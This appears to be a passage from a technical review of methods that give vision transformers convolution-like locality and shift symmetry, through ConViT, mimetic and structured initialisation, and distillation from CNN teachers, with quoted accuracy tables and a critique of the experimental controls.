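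The main comparison was with DeiT, the transformer that Touvron and colleagues trained with their improved recipe. Both networks trained on reduced versions of ImageNet, with more epochs for the smaller versions so that the total number of images processed stayed the same:

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
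| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT with 5% of the images almost matched DeiT with 10%, so at this scale it needed about half as many. It also had more weights (27 million compared with 22 million) and more heads. A second experiment removed these differences and changed one component at a time, using 10% of ImageNet:

| Attention layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% |
| With position weights, random start, fixed gate | 54.6% |
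| With position weights, random start, trainable gate | 56.9% |
| With position weights, convolutional start, fixed gate | 57.4% |
| With position weights, convolutional start, trainable gate | 59.7% |

Adding position weights gives the largest gain, 6.8 points, even when the weights start at random. These weights are a form of relative encoding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no benefit from relative encodings after large-scale pretraining, but they may matter more when a network trains from scratch on less data. The convolutional start adds another 2.8 points with either kind of gate. Because this start makes the heads local, the results suggest that both locality and a shift-symmetric treatment of position help, though they are not a clean test of equivariance because ConViT keeps the patch grid and the absolute encodings.

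Much of the gain did not require learned attention. With the ten convolution-like attention layers frozen at their starting values, the network still reached 54.3% accuracy when trained on 10% of ImageNet, well above DeiT's 47.8%. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 78.6%, slightly below DeiT's 79.1%.

When the gates could change, training reduced the average influence of position in every layer. It fell to about zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in the first five layers continued to rely on position. At the end of training, ConViT's attention was still more local than DeiT's.

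### Starting weights without new layers

In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) leave the transformer's layers unchanged except for their starting weights. They noticed that in pretrained vision transformers, the product $W_q W_k^\top$ of the query and key matrices often resembles a positive multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, while the product of the value and output matrices resembles a negative multiple. Their method gives new networks the same pattern and uses sinusoidal position encodings, which are sines and cosines of the position at several frequencies.

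This start makes attention favour nearby patches. Suppose $W_q W_k^\top$ is the identity and each token is the sum of its content $x_i$ and its encoding $p_i$. The score between two tokens is then $(x_i + p_i)\cdot(x_j + p_j)$. If the contents of different tokens are unrelated, the average score is $p_i \cdot p_j$. Each frequency $\omega$ contributes

$$\sin(\omega i)\sin(\omega j) + \cos(\omega i)\cos(\omega j) = \cos(\omega(i-j)),$$

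which depends only on the offset and is largest when the offset is zero. Attention therefore starts with roughly the same preference for nearby tokens at every position, even though the encodings are absolute.

With 100 epochs of training, the method raised the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, from 86.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 67.3% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gain was 4.1 points with a simple training recipe but only 0.6 with Touvron and colleagues' recipe. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the method scored 91.4%, compared with 90.8% for a network with ConViT's gated layers.

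Trockman and Kolter expected larger gains on smaller datasets, but did not find them when they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Their follow-up, *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026), describes the original method as an attempt to make attention more convolutional at the start of training. The original method's benefit lasted through longer training on CIFAR-10, but the effect of a similar change to the small networks that process each token mostly faded.

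Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, explicitly build the convolutional pattern into the starting weights. Each head starts by copying one randomly chosen neighbour from a 3×3 window, and later weights can combine the copies into a filter, as in the proof that attention can express any convolution. The method calculates query and key matrices that produce this pattern when given position encodings in place of real images.

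An expanded version, *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers* (2025), compares ViT-Tiny networks with three kinds of starting weights:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Mimetic | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Flowers | 64.6% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Pets | 26.6% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% |

The flower and pet datasets have only a few thousand training images. Zheng and colleagues use results like these to argue that convolutional structure matters more when data is scarcer. However, the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so a test on subsets of a single dataset would be more convincing.

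The initial structure is also incomplete. ViT-Tiny has three heads per layer, so one layer can copy at most three of the nine neighbours. The model adds position encodings only at the input, and Zheng and colleagues note that the influence of these encodings may weaken in deeper layers. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) adds that training may not preserve a structure that exists only in the queries and keys.

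Swin offers a more direct route because each attention layer has its own table of relative position biases. Writing the copying pattern into those tables raised a small Swin's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.9% to 91.2%.

### Similar gains without convolution

Better starting weights can help for reasons unrelated to convolution. In *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, Saratchandran and Lucey (2026) try to make attention easier to train. They use the condition number of a matrix, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it can stretch a vector. When the matrix of an attention layer's derivatives has a high condition number, some changes to the weights affect the output far more than others, which slows training.

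Their method starts the query, key and value matrices with a ratio of 1, the lowest possible. This lowers an upper bound on the ratio for the whole layer, and the measured ratio also fell. The method doesn't use the positions of the patches, but it raised ViT-Tiny's accuracy on Pets from 26.7% to 47.7%, matching the mimetic method in the same experiment. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.3%.

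The ordinary networks in this experiment scored almost the same as those of Zheng and colleagues, so the results can be roughly compared. The convolutional start gained 24.3 points on Pets and 5.4 on CIFAR-100, while the conditioned start gained 21.0 and 3.6. Most of the improvement could therefore come from easier optimisation, with convolutional structure adding perhaps two or three points. Park and Kim also argued that transformers do badly on small datasets partly because they are hard to optimise.

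*Procedural Core* (Shinnick, Internò and colleagues, 2026) presents another method without convolution, which trains a tiny transformer on abstract, computer-generated data and expands its weights to initialise larger transformers. Starting from these weights instead of random ones improved ViT-Base by 2.2 points on ImageNet.

### Transformers that keep convolution layers

Hybrid networks retain convolutions after training. CvT uses them to create its tokens and to compute the queries, keys and values, while CoAtNet combines convolution layers with attention. According to Trockman and Kolter, such hybrids tend to reach higher accuracy with less data than plain vision transformers. Because convolutions supply the locality and shift symmetry, the hybrids' success does not show that attention can acquire either property. *IBiT* (2025) takes an intermediate approach that uses learned masks to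 approximate a CNN's inductive biases. It reports much better accuracy on small datasets without a teacher.

### Learning from a CNN's predictions and features

Distillation can train a transformer to imitate a CNN without changing the transformer's starting weights. Touvron and colleagues added a distillation token next to the class token. This token exchanges information with the patches through attention, and training pushes its output towards the teacher's prediction and the class token's output towards the true label. They found that CNNs made especially good teachers. Their best distilled transformer reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.1% for their reference model without a teacher.

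A student transformer seems to acquire some of its CNN teacher's structure by learning from the teacher's predictions. *ConViT* reports that DeiT's attention was more local when DeiT learned from a CNN. But a prediction describes the whole image, so it doesn't directly tell the student where the CNN found each feature.

*Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (2022) trains a transformer to match a small CNN's internal features as well as the image labels. Adaptive Locality Guidance, a later version by Rostand, Hsu and Lu, changes the strength of the CNN's guidance during training.

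### Keeping the teacher's features in place

Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, argue that many distillation methods lose what a transformer most needs from a CNN. These methods average the teacher's features over the image or convert them into class scores, which discards the spatial grid. A student with convolutions can rebuild spatial structure through its own layers, but a plain transformer has no such mechanism. Choi and colleagues therefore keep the features on a grid throughout the transfer, in three steps:

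1. For each stage of the CNN, a learned weighted average combines the features from all the transformer's layers. The method then resizes the result to match the CNN's grid.
2. Two further operations emphasise useful channels and positions. One of them can adjust where it samples the grid, to follow the outlines of objects.
3. Cross-attention combines the two networks. Each position in the student's grid supplies a query, and the teacher's grid supplies the keys and values.

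The training loss adds the squared difference between the teacher's and student's features, measured after the first and third steps, to the usual classification loss. After training, the method discards the teacher and all three steps, leaving an unmodified transformer that runs as fast as before.

The main student was DeiT-Ti, the smallest version of DeiT. The teacher for CIFAR-100 and Flowers was a 56-layer ResNet that received each image at only 32×32 pixels. All teachers and students trained from scratch, without outside data.

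| What the student learns from | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.08% | 50.06% |
| Teacher's class probabilities | 69.10% | 48.95% |
| Teacher's features, averaged over positions | 68.59% | 49.06% |
| Locality guidance | 77.38% | 67.02% |
| Adaptive locality guidance | 81.98% | 68.54% |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 82.42% | 70.31% |

The 17.34-point gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but adaptive locality guidance had already achieved all but 0.44 points of it. Both versions of locality guidance keep the grid and still differ by 4.6 points, so other factors matter too. The baseline is also low, since a comparable transformer in Zheng and colleagues' experiments reached 71.7% on CIFAR-100 with labels alone and ordinary starting weights.

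Choi and colleagues improved all seven transformers they tested. CvT, which already contains convolutions, gained only 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, from 74.29% to 77.29%. We would expect this small gain if the teacher partly replaces missing convolutional structure, but a stronger starting model also has less room to improve.

The benefit was larger with less data. With 20% of CIFAR-100, or 10,000 images, accuracy rose from 31.03% to 67.62%, which is higher than the 64.65% the student reached in the same experiment with all 50,000 images and no teacher. The advantage over adaptive locality guidance was 2.8 points with 20% of the data and 1.3 with all of it. On 20% of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 65.83% to 93.20%.

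These comparisons measure how much data the student needs, which may differ from how much the whole procedure needs. Choi and colleagues describe using one fixed teacher per dataset. If that teacher had trained on all 50,000 images, a student trained on 10,000 would have benefited indirectly from the other 40,000.

### Students that surpass their teachers

The CIFAR-100 teacher scored only 70.43%, 12 points below its student. More surprisingly, on Chaoyang, a set of about 6,000 microscope images of bowel tissue, DeiT-Ti scored 82.00% without a teacher, already above the CNN's 77.20%. Learning from the CNN still raised its score to 86.35%.

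On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the teacher scored 36.40%. Distillation raised DeiT-Ti from 17.69% to 48.36% and another transformer, T2T-7, from 26.73% to 54.59%. Six of the seven transformers scored lower than the teacher before distillation, so Choi and colleagues' statement that the teacher was far below every student is true only of the scores after distillation.

They conclude that a student could not achieve this by copying a weaker model's decisions, so it must have learned how the teacher organises space. The first claim is convincing, but the scores alone don't establish the second, because the student also learns from the correct labels and receives a much sharper image than the teacher. Matching another network's features might also discourage memorisation, whatever structure those features have.

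### Scrambling the teacher's grid

In the most informative control, Choi and colleagues kept the teacher but rearranged its features, using one random reordering of the grid positions for every image in a run. The features contained the same information, but in the wrong places. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.42% to 68.36%, leaving only 3.28 of the 17.34 points gained. This is close to the results of the methods that discard the grid.

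The reordering affects the student only through the features it must match. In the cross-attention step, the output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right) v_j.$$

Reordering the teacher's keys and values together only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from the two losses, which compare each student position with the wrong teacher position.

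With this mismatch, the targets lose their locality because neighbouring patches no longer have neighbouring targets. When an object moves one step across the image, its target features jump to an unrelated position instead of moving one step. A patch showing a dog's ear might also have to match the CNN's features for its paw, which would be a problem even if the teacher had no shift symmetry. The control therefore shows that spatial correspondence matters, but not that translation equivariance causes the gain.

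In a strict sense, scrambling does not even remove equivariance from the targets. Let $f$ be an exactly equivariant teacher and $P$ the reordering. Then

$$P f(T_s x) = P T_s f(x) = (P T_s P^{-1})\, P f(x).$$

The scrambled features still change in a fixed way when the image shifts, so they are still equivariant in the general sense. But this change no longer matches how the student's tokens move.

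Two other controls could separate these explanations. One would move the teacher's whole grid by a fixed cyclic shift. This keeps neighbours together and, because cyclic shifts commute, preserves the response to further shifts, but it gives each patch the wrong content. If accuracy fell as far as with scrambling, misplaced content would be enough to explain the drop. The other would use a locally connected teacher with similar accuracy. This keeps the grid and locality but removes weight sharing, so any loss of accuracy would be better evidence that shift symmetry helps.

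Choi and colleagues' other controls are less informative. Replacing the cross-attention step with a version that uses fully connected projections of the flattened grid lowered accuracy to 79.80%, a much smaller drop than scrambling caused. When they removed the teacher but kept the extra module, training did not converge. This shows that the module does not automatically help, but a failed training run is a poor baseline for measuring the teacher's contribution.

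### Stability is not the same as equivariance

Choi and colleagues also shifted, scaled or rotated images and measured the cosine similarity between the students' features for the original and altered versions. The distilled students' features were almost as stable as a CNN's, and they took this as evidence that distillation had transferred translation equivariance itself.

However, the test compares the two sets of features without first undoing the shift, so it measures invariance. Suppose a feature map changes from $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ when the image moves one step. This is perfect equivariance, but the cosine similarity is 0. A map that stays at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ wherever the object goes has a similarity of 1, although it contains no information about position. A high score could therefore mean the student has learned to ignore position. A test of equivariance would shift the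 features back before comparing them, as Bruintjes and colleagues did.

The student's design also prevents exact equivariance to most shifts, because it keeps its absolute position encodings and 16-pixel patches. Its grid also does not match the teacher's. The teacher receives the 224-pixel image reduced to 32 pixels, so the cells of its three feature grids are 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide in the original image. The smallest shift that moves both the student's patches and the teacher's cells by whole steps is 112 pixels, half the width of the image.

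On Tiny-ImageNet, the distilled transformer attended over longer distances than a transformer trained without a teacher or one trained with locality guidance. Its attention was closer to that of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. This suggests that a CNN teacher can improve a transformer's accuracy without making its attention more local.
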